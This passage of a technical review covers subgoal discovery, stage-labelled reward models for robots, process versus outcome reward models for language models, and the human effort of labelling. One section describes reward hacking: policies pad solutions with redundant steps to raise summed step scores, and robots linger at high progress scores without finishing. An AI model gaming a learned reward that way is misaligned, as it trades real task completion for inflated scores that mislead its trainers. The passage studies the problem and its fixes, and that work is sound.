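| Task | With curricular subgoals | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85% | 52% |
| Merging | 92% | 49% |
| Intersection | 86% | 36% |
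| Roundabout | 74% | 13% |

At the roundabout, the program's first subgoal was the entrance. The next was the first exit, where the car had to keep going, and a later one was the second exit, where it had to leave. A person might well have named the same places. The method also outperformed the other methods in the intersection and roundabout tasks when it had only one expert trajectory.

The results were less one-sided on two robot tasks. A method without subgoals did about as well as the one with subgoals at guiding a four-legged robot through a U-shaped maze. But when a robot hand had to pick up a ball and move it, only the method with subgoals earned a positive total reward.

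These gains do not show that disagreement is a good way to choose subgoals, because Liu and colleagues did not test subgoals that were random, evenly spaced or chosen by a person. In one experiment they removed the second reward, which hardly affected the merging results but made the highway results much worse. They warn that the method assumes an optimal expert and does not suit tasks that repeat the same short skill.

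### Stages in a learned reward

A program can also learn a reward for the whole task first and then use it to find the stages. *GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) does this with videos of a simulated robot arm. Like IRL, it learns a reward from demonstrations, but it does not model how the demonstrator chooses actions. The videos do not record those actions.

The program represents each frame as a list of objects and the distances between them. It ignores the robot and gives double weight to objects that have moved. A neural network then turns each frame into a vector, so that frames from the same stage of different demonstrations end up close together. The reward increases as the current frame's vector gets closer to the average vector of the final frames.

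In a long task, this reward rises in jumps, for example when a box opens or a shoe lands inside it. The program divides the demonstrations at these jumps and trains a separate reward and policy for each part. In the three tasks for which Protopapa and colleagues show the reward, the jumps were close to where the simulator recorded the ends of the subtasks.

They used 25 demonstrations for each of four long tasks. For comparison, they also trained agents on hand-specified subtasks, each with a hand-written reward. The last column gives the published results of RoboHorizon, a method in which a language model divides the task and writes the rewards.

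| Task | GORDON | Subtasks and rewards specified by hand | RoboHorizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put an item in a drawer | 95.0% | 62.5% | 48.2% |
| Put shoes in a box | 81.5% | 68.7% | 31.2% |
| Take shoes out of a box | 56.2% | 41.2% | 36.5% |
| Empty a container | 64.8% | 23.8% | 40.5% |
| Average | 74.4% | 49.0% | 39.1% |

Agents never completed any of the four tasks when trained with one hand-written reward for the whole task, or with either of two other methods that learn a reward from videos. Dividing the task was therefore essential in these experiments. The comparison with RoboHorizon is less reliable because RoboHorizon's results come from a different implementation of the tasks.

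The hand-specified version had different rewards as well as different subtasks, so the gap doesn't show that automatic subtasks are better than a person's. The rewards are the more likely reason, since the automatic boundaries mostly agreed with the simulator's. An especially important part of GORDON's reward was a bonus given when a classifier, trained on the last 3% of each demonstration, classified the agent as finished. Without any bonus, the agent almost never placed the first shoe in the box and never placed the second.

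Chance may also explain part of the gap. With the hand-written rewards, agents placed each shoe 80% of the time, with a standard deviation of 44.7 points over five training runs. Four perfect runs and one complete failure would give exactly these figures, so a single bad run could account for most of the difference from GORDON's success rates of 98.8% and 95.0% on the same two steps.

The method also received the type and position of every object from the simulator. A real robot would have to detect the objects with a camera. However, the reward still separated successes from failures when the researchers added errors of about 1 cm to the positions.

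### Subgoals from a language model

The methods so far all learn subgoals from demonstrations. *Skill-Latent Rewards* (Shoaeinaeini and Harrison, 2026) uses no demonstrations. Its method, SKILL-LR, is ordinary reinforcement learning with a known sparse reward, not IRL. A large language model proposes several lists of subgoals, and the program trains an agent with each list and keeps the list that works best.

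In one task, an agent on a small grid has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The best list of subgoals contained only those three steps. Adding two more, walking to the key and walking to the door, slowed learning and lowered returns.

While the agent acts, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, uses an image of the grid to identify the current subgoal. The language model also writes several possible reward functions for the subgoals and selects one after the program has tested them in the environment. At each step, another network uses this reward function to predict the final return, and the agent's reward is the change in that prediction.

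On an 8×8 grid, SKILL-LR learned faster and more consistently over four training runs than four other methods. One was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which was trained on only the task reward. Another was a version of SKILL-LR that ignored the subgoals. PPO eventually caught up and in some cases finished about 5% ahead, so SKILL-LR's advantage was that it learned in fewer environment steps.

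On a harder task with two keys and two doors, SKILL-LR again learned faster than PPO. The other three methods each broke down numerically in at least two of their three runs, so the comparison is a poor test of whether subgoals improve the reward.

SKILL-LR also depends on human knowledge. CLIP first had to learn what each subgoal looks like on the grid, and its training labels came from a program that applied handwritten rules to the simulator's internal state. One rule was wrong in the unusual case where the agent had opened the door and then dropped the key. The rule gave "pick up the key" as the current subgoal, but the trained model correctly chose "go to the goal".

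### What a person's naming adds

The table compares these methods with HI-IRL, in which a person names the subgoals. The mistakes in the fourth column follow from how each method works, and only some of them appeared in experiments.

| Method | What it had to work with | What becomes a subgoal | Likely mistake | What a person could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HI-IRL | One full demonstration, named subgoals, then help with failures | A place the person considers necessary | A forgotten or unnecessary place | The person's own list |
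| HIRL | Five demonstrations in the parking task | A change in movement | A bounce or a turn that does not matter | A region on a plot |
| Bayesian subgoals | Demonstrations and a model of the environment | A place that explains the actions | A subgoal the expert never had | A map of probabilities |
| Curricular subgoals | 25 trajectories in most tests | A state where estimates suddenly disagree | No subgoal where disagreement rises gradually | A state from a demonstration |
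| GORDON | 25 videos and object positions | A jump in the learned reward | A stage that does not move any object | A moment in a video |
| SKILL-LR | A task reward and rules for labels | A step in a language model's list | A step the agent does not need | A sentence |

Having a person name subgoals saves the most effort when there are few demonstrations. HIRL finds subgoals by detecting changes that recur across demonstrations, so it needs several, whereas a person can name a doorway as a subgoal before giving any. On the 40-step route, five full demonstrations take 200 steps. In the same number of steps, a person using HI-IRL could give one full demonstration and eight partial ones of the 20-step middle subtask. This advantage disappears if the program needs five full demonstrations anyway to learn the reward, because it can find subgoals in them without extra human effort.

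A person also knows things the demonstrations do not show, such as whether a door the expert always uses is necessary or merely convenient. But a program can measure where the agent's estimates disagree, which a person cannot see by looking at a map.

Krishnan and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison within IRL. They briefly claim that in tasks where the right structure was known, HIRL's best reward was within 10% of what perfect prior knowledge achieved. If that holds more widely, a person who names the right subgoals adds little once there are enough demonstrations. But they do not explain how they supplied that knowledge or give separate figures for it. Protopapa and colleagues' comparison changed the rewards along with the subtasks, and Šošić and colleagues compared the positions of subgoals but did not train an agent on the ones they had marked themselves. None of these experiments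 isolates the value of having a person name the subgoals. To do that, researchers would have to give the same IRL program the same demonstrations twice, once with a person's subgoals and once with automatic ones, and measure the time the person spent.

A person could also check automatic subgoals instead of naming them from scratch. This would be easiest with GORDON, because the person could watch a few seconds of video around each boundary. A task with three stages has two boundaries, so checking all 25 demonstrations would mean watching 50 short clips, and checking five would mean watching ten. The person could delete a boundary that marks nothing important, but would be less likely to notice a missing one, because it would have no clip.

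## Stage labels for robots and step labels for language models

People can also mark the stages of a task themselves instead of checking automatic labels. Some robotics researchers have people mark the stages in hundreds of recordings, then train a reward model to recognise how far a robot has got. Developers of language models have done something similar with written solutions, having people mark each step as right or wrong.

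In both approaches, the labels determine what score each moment or step should get, and the program learns to predict that score in new cases, so neither is IRL. This avoids the problem that many rewards fit the same behaviour, but the score measures progress or correctness as the labellers define it, regardless of what the demonstrator wanted. Labellers also usually work through recordings afterwards, whereas in HI-IRL the person helps when the agent fails.

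### What SARM's annotators mark

In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) built a reward model for folding T-shirts, which takes a person up to three minutes when the shirt starts out crumpled. They wrote two labelling protocols. The coarse one has five stages: grab the shirt, move it to the centre of the table, flatten it, fold it and put it in the corner. The fine one has eight, mainly because it splits folding into separate movements.

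Annotators watched video from an overhead camera and noted the first and last frame of each stage, along with serious mistakes such as an arm hitting the table hard. The researchers left recordings out of the training data if they contained such a mistake or lacked a stage. They used 500 recordings with coarse labels and 200 others with fine labels. If each stage occurs once per recording, annotators marked about 4,100 stretches of video.

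Nobody had to put a number on progress. The program calculates the average share of time $\bar\alpha_k$ that each stage takes across all the recordings, then gives frame $t$ in stage $k$ the score

$$y_t=P_{k-1}+\bar\alpha_k\,\frac{t-s_k}{e_k-s_k},$$

where $s_k$ and $e_k$ are the first and last frames of the stage and $P_{k-1}$ is the total share of the earlier stages. In the coarse recordings, the five shares are 5%, 5%, 25%, 55% and 10%, so a flat shirt always scores 0.35 and a half-folded one about 0.63.

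The usual alternative is to score each frame by the fraction of the recording that has elapsed. Suppose two people each take 10 seconds to fetch and centre a shirt, then flatten it, then take 60 seconds to fold it and put it away. If flattening takes one person 30 seconds and the other 90, the flat shirt scores 0.40 in the first recording and 0.63 in the second. Chen and colleagues report that such labels can range from 0.2 to 0.8 for the same state.

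Within a stage, however, the score still depends on time, so the labels keep rising even if someone half-flattens the shirt, lets it slip and starts again.

### From labels to a folding robot

SARM uses two neural networks. The first predicts the current stage from the positions of the robot's joints and nine images, one from the start of the attempt and eight from roughly the last eight seconds. The second uses that prediction to estimate progress within the stage, and the formula above combines the stage and the progress estimate. Training sometimes adds earlier frames in reverse order to the end of a clip, so that the data also includes examples of progress being lost.

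Chen and colleagues tested the scores on 36 attempts by a real robot, split equally among successes, partial successes and failures. SARM classified 35 correctly. ReWiND, a reward model that learns from elapsed time and has no stages, classified 27 correctly. Without the reversed frames, SARM got 30 right because it scored failures too highly. It got 20 right with only the 200 finely labelled recordings and 32 with only the 500 coarsely labelled ones. Annotators' time may therefore be better spent labelling more recordings in less detail, though the two sets contain different demonstrations.

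The main use of the scores is to choose which parts of the human demonstrations the robot should copy. The researchers call this reward-aligned behaviour cloning, and it is imitation learning. For each stretch of 25 actions, a little under a second, the program calculates how much the score rises:

- If it rises by more than 0.01, the stretch gets a weight of 1. A demonstrator who kept up that pace would finish in about 83 seconds.
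- If it falls, the stretch gets a weight of 0.
- If it rises by less than 0.01, the weight depends on how the rise compares with the average. With an average rise of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.005, a stretch with an average rise gets a weight of 0.5.

The researchers had 200 hours of folding demonstrations, including a 20-hour subset in which every demonstration took less than two minutes. They fine-tuned the same pretrained robot policy in four ways and tested each version 12 times on each task.

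| Training | Fold a flat shirt | Fold a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Copy all 200 hours | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Copy only the fast demonstrations | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Weight by ReWiND's scores | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Weight by SARM's scores | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

Weighting by SARM's scores clearly helped. On crumpled shirts, the gap was 8 to 0, and one that large would arise by chance only about once in 800 comparisons. The evidence that SARM's scores work better than ReWiND's is weaker. That gap was 8 to 3, and one at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The two models also differ in design, not only in labels, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of the annotators' work.

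Stage labels may matter less on shorter tasks. When the robot had to unload dishes from a rack, SARM classified 30 of 36 attempts correctly and ReWiND classified 28.

### Stages from a simulator or from video

Two earlier methods use stages in ordinary reinforcement learning. *DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) takes them from a simulator. For a robot opening a cabinet door, a person writes two yes-or-no tests, one for whether the robot has grasped the handle and one for whether the door is open far enough. The hand-written reward for the same task has over 100 lines of code.

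For each stage $k$, DrS trains a discriminator to tell attempts that got past the stage from attempts that didn't. The reward is

$$R(s')=k+\tfrac13\tanh\big(D_k(s')\big),$$

where $D_k$ is the discriminator's output. Rewards in stage 1 therefore lie between 0.67 and 1.33 and those in stage 2 between 1.67 and 2.33, so a later stage always pays more. In many imitation methods, the discriminator instead separates the agent's behaviour from the expert's. Once the agent has learned to imitate the expert, there is nothing left to separate, and the discriminator is useless for training another agent. Success and failure remain different, so a new agent can reuse the reward from DrS.

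Mu and colleagues learned a reward for picking up and placing 74 objects and reused it to train an agent on 1,600 others. The agent learned faster with this reward than with one that only counted stages, and about as well as with the hand-written reward. Merging the three stages into two slowed learning, and the agent failed with only one stage. Changing the distance at which an object counted as "placed" from 2.5 to 10 cm made little difference. People therefore seem to need to specify roughly the right stages, but not their exact boundaries.

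REDS, the method in *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations*, needs no stage tests while the agent practises, because it recognises the current subtask from camera images. In simulation, a program labelled the 50 demonstrations for each task. For a real furniture-assembly task, in which the robot had to attach a table leg, people labelled 300 demonstrations. After 150 practice attempts, the average number of completed subtasks rose from 1.10 to 2.45 with REDS. With DrS, it rose only from 1.05 to 1.10, even though a person told DrS which stage the robot was in. REDS still had trouble with small visual changes, such as the leg turning as the robot screwed it in.

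| Method | What people supply | What the program needs during practice | Use of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrS | A test for each stage, with demonstrations optional | Stage tests and a success signal | Reward |
| REDS | Demonstrations with every frame assigned to a subtask | Camera images | Reward |
| SARM | Start and end frames of each stage | No practice in the folding experiment | Weights for human demonstrations |

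Chen and colleagues also tested REDS on T-shirts. They criticise the REDS reward for rising in steps and report a score equivalent to 21 correct classifications out of 36. Their breakdown by type of attempt adds up to 27 correct, the same as ReWiND, so the comparison is unreliable.

### Reusing the labels for new tasks

A protocol for T-shirts can't be used for washing dishes, so *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces task-specific stages with 21 basic actions, such as pouring or pulling, that recur across tasks. These actions cover more than 90% of the time in 200 hours of recordings from 100 tasks. One network recognises the current action, and a second uses it to estimate how much of the attempt remains. The second network learns from elapsed time, which the first SARM paper had criticised as a label. The human labels now help the program recognise what the robot is doing,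 but no longer determine the score.

Here, the score is a reward for reinforcement learning on a real robot. Just once, people annotate about 100 of the robot's attempts to adapt the reward model to the robot's mistakes. The robot then practises without further labels, although someone still has to reset the scene. The table shows the results after three rounds of practice from the same starting policy.

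| Reward during practice | Flat shorts | Crumpled shorts | Whiteboard cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 10 of 20 |
| Success or failure, recorded by a person | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 11 of 20 |
| General-purpose reward model, fine-tuned | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 13 of 20 |
| SARM2 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 18 of 20 |

SARM2's advantage over the sparse reward is larger than chance would usually produce. Its advantage over the other reward model, which learned from the same annotated attempts, is less certain. The paper argues that the sparse reward made the policy worse on crumpled shorts, but a fall from 4 successes to 2 in 12 trials could easily be chance.

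Researchers disagree about how to score setbacks. *Grana* (2026) combines stage boundaries with judgements of how well the robot is acting. After a failure, progress within the current stage resets and builds up again as the robot retries, but the robot keeps its credit for completed stages. *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (2026) argues that later failures can cancel earlier achievements, and that dividing a task into stages by hand is subjective. The first SARM paper describes an example of such a failure. The robot had almost finished folding a shirt, then crumpled it and put it in the corner, so it would be wrong to give permanent credit for flattening the shirt. *Event2Reward* (2026) instead learns from comparisons between moments in the same attempt, using both successes and failures.

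### Labels made by models

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, can now do much of the labelling. For *ProcVLM* (2026), a model processes a whole recording, lists the subtasks and marks when each begins and ends. A program then turns this outline into a label for every frame. *PDRVLA* (2026) describes subtask labels for 1.88 million recordings, about 20,000 hours. Some labels came with the original data, and a model produced the rest from only 78 million of the 1.79 billion frames. *PDRVLA* uses these labels to train a robot's policy rather than a reward model.

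At that scale, people could check only a small sample by hand, and the number of labels doesn't show that they are correct or useful. *An Empirical Study on Stage-Information Interfaces for VLA Fine-Tuning* (2026) warns that detailed labels do not automatically improve a policy.

Other methods need few stage labels or none. *RARM* (2026) computes a reward by comparing the robot's current view with a single successful demonstration. According to the paper, progress models can give high rewards to states that look right but are physically wrong.

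*RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this problem. A robot has to open a drawer, put something in and close it. If it closes an empty drawer, the last image still looks like success. To teach the reward model that order matters, the program cuts up successful demonstrations and rearranges the pieces, for example so that the robot closes the drawer before placing the object. It sets the target score to zero from the first out-of-place piece onward. The program decides where to cut based on changes in its own progress estimates.

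On 18 simulated tasks that were not in the reward model's training data, the robot succeeded 31.8% of the time, compared with 22.6% for the best alternative and 7.8% for imitation alone. The rearrangement can penalise a valid order because the program has no information about which steps must come first, which a person could supply in a sentence.

### One wrong step in a written solution

Suppose a language model is asked how many pens are left after a teacher buys 5 boxes of 12 pens and gives 4 pens to each of 13 pupils. The answer is 8, but the model makes a mistake in its third step.

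| Step | What the model writes | Human step label | Correct answers in 8 continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 12 = 60 | Right | 7 |
| 2 | 13 × 4 = 52 | Right | 7 |
| 3 | 60 − 52 = 12 | Wrong | 1 |
| 4 | The answer is 12 | Not needed | 0 |

An outcome reward model learns from one label for the whole solution, which here is "wrong". It needs many solutions to learn which steps tend to lead to wrong answers. A process reward model learns from the labels in the third column, so it can learn that the first two steps are sound and the subtraction is not. The two kinds of label differ more when errors cancel out. If the language model then made up four pens that the teacher keeps, it would reach 8, and the outcome label would be "right".

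Step labels differ from subgoals because nobody chooses the steps in advance. Another correct solution might subtract each pupil's pens in turn and never include 52. The labeller therefore judges whether each step is valid, rather than whether the model has reached a particular intermediate result. Stage labels for robots are closer to subgoals, since they mark how far the robot has got along a fixed sequence.

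### Two studies with human step labels

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared step labels with final-answer labels on primary-school maths problems. They collected roughly 10,000 step labels. Training on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as training on steps, and needed less labelling. But correct reasoning required either step labels or a reward model that imitated them. On these simple problems, a reward model trained only on final answers partly imitated step labels. Their best methods reduced the share of wrong final answers from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and the share of correct answers reached by faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%.

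*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder competition problems and far more labels, covering about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Labellers stopped at the first mistake. The study used the reward models only to choose the best of up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, not to train the language model.

| How the solution was chosen | Problems solved |
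|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% |
| Most common final answer | 69.6% |

The process model led the outcome model by 29 problems. The two models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran smaller experiments in which they trained both kinds of model on the same solutions, with labels from a large reward model instead of humans. The models trained on step labels did better in these experiments too.

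They also tested which solutions are worth labelling. The most useful were those with wrong final answers that the current reward model rated highly. Choosing mainly these made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing at random, an estimate that comes from the smaller experiments with simulated labellers. The method works because it finds the reward model's confident mistakes, but it requires knowing the correct final answers.

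### Step labels without people

If the final answer is known, a program can label the steps itself. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) has a language model continue from each step several times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. The last column of the table about pens gives an example. A step's score can be the fraction of continuations that succeed, such as 7/8 for the second step. Alternatively, a step can count as good if any continuation succeeds. Under the second rule, the wrong subtraction would count as good because one continuation corrected the mistake.

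These labels measure how likely the model is to succeed from a step, not whether the step is correct. A correct step in a very hard problem may have no successful continuations. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models trained on such labels usually perform and generalise worse than those trained on labels from people or from another language model acting as a judge.

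### Training on the final answer alone

A simpler option is to do without step scores. *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result. The program might compare a number with the known answer or run tests on code. This method doesn't require training a reward model or collecting human preferences.

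This is a sparse reward, and a common way to learn from it is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and each solution's reward is compared with the group's average:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

If two of eight solutions are correct, each correct one gets a value of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every word in a solution gets that solution's value, so training discourages the two correct steps about the pens as much as the wrong one. This tends to even out over many solutions, because correct steps appear more often in successful ones.

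If all eight solutions are wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time gets at least one right answer in only 8% of its groups of eight. The method works because a pretrained language model already solves many problems some of the time, unlike the untrained robot that needs a million attempts to cross two rooms.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used reinforcement learning with only rule-based checks of the answer and its format to raise a model's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. The developers had also tried process reward models but abandoned them for three reasons. First, a step in general reasoning is hard to define. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is right, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Third, the policy finds ways to exploit a learned reward model once it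 is part of the training.

### How policies exploit a learned score

Suppose a process reward model gives each sound step 0.9, and training maximises the sum. A correct solution in four steps scores 3.6. If the language model adds six steps that only restate known information, it scores 9. Those steps are correct, so more accurate labels would not remove the incentive to add them. The same problem arises when a robot collects a doorway bonus again and again.

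*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the exploitation to this use of sums. In its experiments, training on summed step scores collapsed almost at once. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues replaced the sum of future scores with the lowest one, so that extra steps add no reward and a single bad step limits the value of the steps before it. The model then performed about as well as it did when trained with checkable answers, in 30% of the training steps. The best result came from adding checkable answers for a tenth of the problems. Learned step scores can therefore still be useful in training, particularly when combined with some reliable checks.

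The same problem arises with rewards for robots. In RoboLongR, the reward at every step is the current progress score, and an attempt ends when the robot succeeds. A robot that reaches a score of 0.9 with 400 steps left earns about 88 in discounted reward by waiting there, but only about 1 by finishing at once. Chen, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can favour long, unfinished attempts. When three attempts in a row fail despite a score above 0.65, their program retrains the reward model to score all three at zero throughout. This can remove credit for steps the robot did correctly. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) uses potential-based shaping to stop its progress scores from changing the best policy.

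SARM's weighting of demonstrations is much less exposed to this problem. The robot does not produce the recordings that the reward model scores, so it cannot learn to produce misleading ones. But this also limits the robot to learning from what people have already demonstrated.

### Whether to pay for human labels

For mathematics and code with checkable results, the case for buying human step labels in bulk is now weak. Training on final answers doesn't need step labels, and models can label far more steps than people can. Human labels also go out of date, because a policy makes new kinds of mistakes as it learns. Harder problems need more expert labellers, and the policy can still exploit a reward model trained on their labels.

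The case for human step labels is stronger when a correct result is not enough or no program can check it. A proof has no final number to compare, and a tutor needs sound reasoning as well as the right answer. Uesato and colleagues' results suggest that training on final answers alone leaves more faulty reasoning behind correct answers than training with step feedback. People can also label a small set of solutions to test whether an automatic judge finds the first mistake, which takes far fewer labels than training a reward model from scratch.

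Human stage labels for robots are easier to justify than step labels for language models. A program can compare two numerical answers, but judging whether a shirt is flat enough to fold takes a camera and a learned model. A real robot also can't make millions of attempts until it succeeds by chance. Marking where a stage begins and ends requires much less expertise than checking a competition proof, and the 100 annotated attempts in *SARM2* served three rounds of practice. It would make sense to label failures that the reward model scores highly, as Lightman and colleagues did with wrong solutions, because additional successful demonstrations will not correct mistakes such as treating an empty drawer as a finished task.

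## How much work the human does

Pan and colleagues measure human work by the number of steps that someone demonstrates. A person who used HI-IRL with a real robot would have more to do than that:

- name the subgoals and put them in order;
- build a test that shows whether the robot has reached each one;
- watch the robot's attempts, unless a program can do so;
- decide whether an attempt has failed;
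- demonstrate the failed subtask;
- stop doing something else whenever the robot needs help, and return to it afterwards.

The table shows which of these tasks the common measures include, and who or what did them in the experiments by Pan and colleagues.

| Part of the work | Demonstrated steps | Number of queries | Minutes | In the HI-IRL experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming subgoals | No | No | Yes, if timing starts early enough | A person, untimed |
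| Building tests | No | No | Yes, if timing starts early enough | A complete map made this easy |
| Watching attempts | No | No | Yes | A program |
| Deciding whether one failed | No | Only if inspections count as queries | Yes | A time limit |
| Demonstrating | Yes | One per demonstration, whatever its length | Yes | Dijkstra's algorithm |
| Switching attention | No | Roughly, as one switch per query | Only the delay | Nobody had to |

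Time in minutes captures more of the human's work than other measures do, but a minute of pushing a robot arm around may be more tiring than a minute of watching it. Many researchers therefore also use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on which people rate such things as mental demand, physical demand, effort and frustration. People usually fill it in after a whole session, so the ratings don't show which part of the work was hard.

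### A break-even example

Suppose naming the subgoals takes 10 minutes, each partial demonstration takes one minute less than a full one, and the robot fails equally often with either kind of help. Naming the subgoals then saves the person time only if the robot fails more than 10 times.

This assumes that nobody has to watch the robot. A sensor might report that the robot has reached the target, while a person still has to see whether it got through each doorway. If that takes 15 seconds per attempt, then after $N$ attempts and $F$ failures the person has saved

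$$F-10-\frac{N}{4}$$

minutes. The number of failures needed to break even now depends on the number of attempts.

| Attempts | Minutes spent naming and watching | Failures needed to break even | Share of attempts that must fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 15 | 75% |
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 100 | 35 | 35 | 35% |
| 400 | 110 | 110 | 28% |

If the robot fails in a quarter of its attempts or fewer, the person saves no time overall, because watching the robot takes at least as much time as the partial demonstrations save.

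A robot will also fail less often as it learns. Suppose it fails 25 of its first 50 attempts and five of the next 50. Over all 100 attempts, using subgoals saves the person 30 minutes of demonstrating but takes 35 minutes of naming and watching, a net loss of five minutes. If they stopped watching after the first 50 attempts and gave full demonstrations from then on, they would spend 22.5 minutes to save 25.

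Alternatively, someone could write a program that detects when the robot passes a doorway. If this took 30 minutes, it would take less time than watching once the robot had made more than 120 attempts. With the 10 minutes of naming, the person would break even after 40 failures, however many attempts the robot made.

### Five people and a maze

Few studies have measured the effort of people who supply subgoals. *Active Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Niu and Gu, 2020) describes one, a course project with five participants aged 23 to 25. The method combined imitation learning with reinforcement learning and did not infer a reward. A simulated four-legged robot had already learned to walk to nearby points, and it had 500 steps to reach a target in a maze. Participants used a mouse to place subgoals, each nearer the target but not too far from the robot.

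After 30 practice episodes, each person did 100 episodes with each of three methods. The basic method was DAgger, which learned from every subgoal the person gave. The multi-policy method trained several policies on the same data and started each episode at a position where those policies disagreed strongly.

The reward-based method did not choose its questions at all. It chose which answers to keep. If the robot failed to reach the target, the program deleted each answer from that episode with probability

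$$p=e^{-t_d},$$

where $t_d$ is the number of steps from that answer to the end of the episode. The program therefore always deleted the last answer, deleted the one before it 37% of the time, and the one before that 14% of the time. If each step is one answer, this removes only about 1.6 answers per failed episode on average.

The reward-based method reached a success rate above 60% within 100 episodes. It needed the fewest demonstrations to get past 50%, although plain DAgger needed fewer to reach lower success rates. The multi-policy method had a lower success rate than plain DAgger and needed the most demonstrations. Participants rated the multi-policy method as more physically demanding than plain DAgger, and the reward-based method as less demanding than plain DAgger.

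These results are weak evidence that starting where policies disagree can make more work for real people. Five people are too few for reliable ratings, and the published questionnaire repeats the success question in place of the effort question. Niu and Gu counted demonstrations but did not report how long they took. Deleting an answer doesn't recover the time someone spent giving it, so any saving must come from the robot learning faster.

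### Demonstrating on a real robot

Saving a minute per demonstration may be optimistic. Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, timed eight people as they gave 168 demonstrations to a robot arm. The participants guided the arm by hand, with a joystick or with hand gestures. The robot only replayed the recordings, so the study measures the work of demonstrating, not the success of a learning method. The table shows average times and mental demand on a scale from 1 to 7.

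| Control | Picking up a peg | Wrapping a cable | Successful replays of cable wrapping | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-guiding | 17 s | 24 s | 58% | 1.7 |
| Joystick | 26 s | 65 s | 53% | 3.9 |
| Gestures | 38 s | 75 s | 49% | 3.7 |

The number of demonstrations doesn't measure how much work each one takes. Wrapping the cable took three times as long with gestures as with hand-guiding. But the joystick was the least physically demanding method, and 99% of its peg recordings replayed successfully, compared with 88% for hand-guiding.

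These times change the break-even example. If a partial demonstration covers half of the cable task, it saves 37 seconds per failure with gestures, so the person recovers the 10 minutes spent on naming after about 16 failures. With hand-guiding it saves 12 seconds, so recovering that time takes 50 failures. If the person using hand-guiding also has to watch each attempt for 15 seconds, they lose time even when every attempt fails. Partial demonstrations are therefore most useful on tasks that take a long time to demonstrate.

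People also make demonstrations that fail. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), 18 novices steered a robot remotely to put a mug in a box. Six of them used the standard display and succeeded in 320 of 600 trials, or about 1.9 attempts per success. An expert succeeded in 360 of 400, or about 1.1 attempts per success. With a better display, novices succeeded in 441 of 600 trials, though the paper reports no statistical tests for this difference. The HI-IRL experiments leave out the work of failed attempts because their demonstrations come from Dijkstra's algorithm, which produces none.

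Demonstrators also spend time practising. *How to Train Your Robots?* (2025) measured how long 12 students practised before they felt ready to demonstrate. They needed less practice for hand-guiding than for remote control, but half of them already considered themselves experts in training robots.

### Naming a few moments or showing the whole movement

Recording keyframes is similar to naming subgoals because the person picks a few important positions and leaves the rest to the program. Akgun, Cakmak and colleagues (2012), in *Trajectories and Keyframes for Kinesthetic Teaching*, compared this with recording the whole movement. They asked 34 students with no experience of robotics to teach a humanoid robot by guiding its arm. The robot learned to imitate the movements without inferring a reward.

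For skills with a physical goal, such as stacking a block, 16 people fully succeeded with continuous recordings and nine with keyframes. People who recorded keyframes often forgot to record the positions that would move the arm around an obstacle. They noticed only when they watched the robot collide with it, and then gave another demonstration. Someone who names subgoals could make the same mistake, so they may need to watch at least one attempt to check their list.

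The comparison isn't entirely fair to keyframes, because people practised less with them. They hardly moved the arm before recording in 17 keyframe sessions, compared with four sessions for continuous movements. Some of the work behind a successful continuous demonstration therefore came before the recording. Ratings of ease and enjoyment did not differ significantly between the two methods.

Akgun and colleagues also gave 22 of the participants a slightly wrong set of keyframes and asked them to correct it. Fourteen fully succeeded, compared with 10 when the same people started from their own keyframes. This gives some support to having people correct automatic subgoals instead of naming them from scratch. But the correction task always came last, so practice may explain the improvement.

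People may not want to give partial help at first. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), participants could correct part of a robot's movement, but after two demonstrations the robot was still so far from doing the task that they chose to demonstrate the whole movement again. This is another reason to give HI-IRL a few more full demonstrations at the start.

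### Which questions people find hard

Answers that contain little information are not always easy to give. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, tested four kinds of answer with 144 people online. Half of them worked on a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags:

- they flew the spacecraft themselves;
- they gave a video of a flight a thumbs-up or thumbs-down;
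- they chose the better of two videos;
- they used a slider to mark the best part of a flight.

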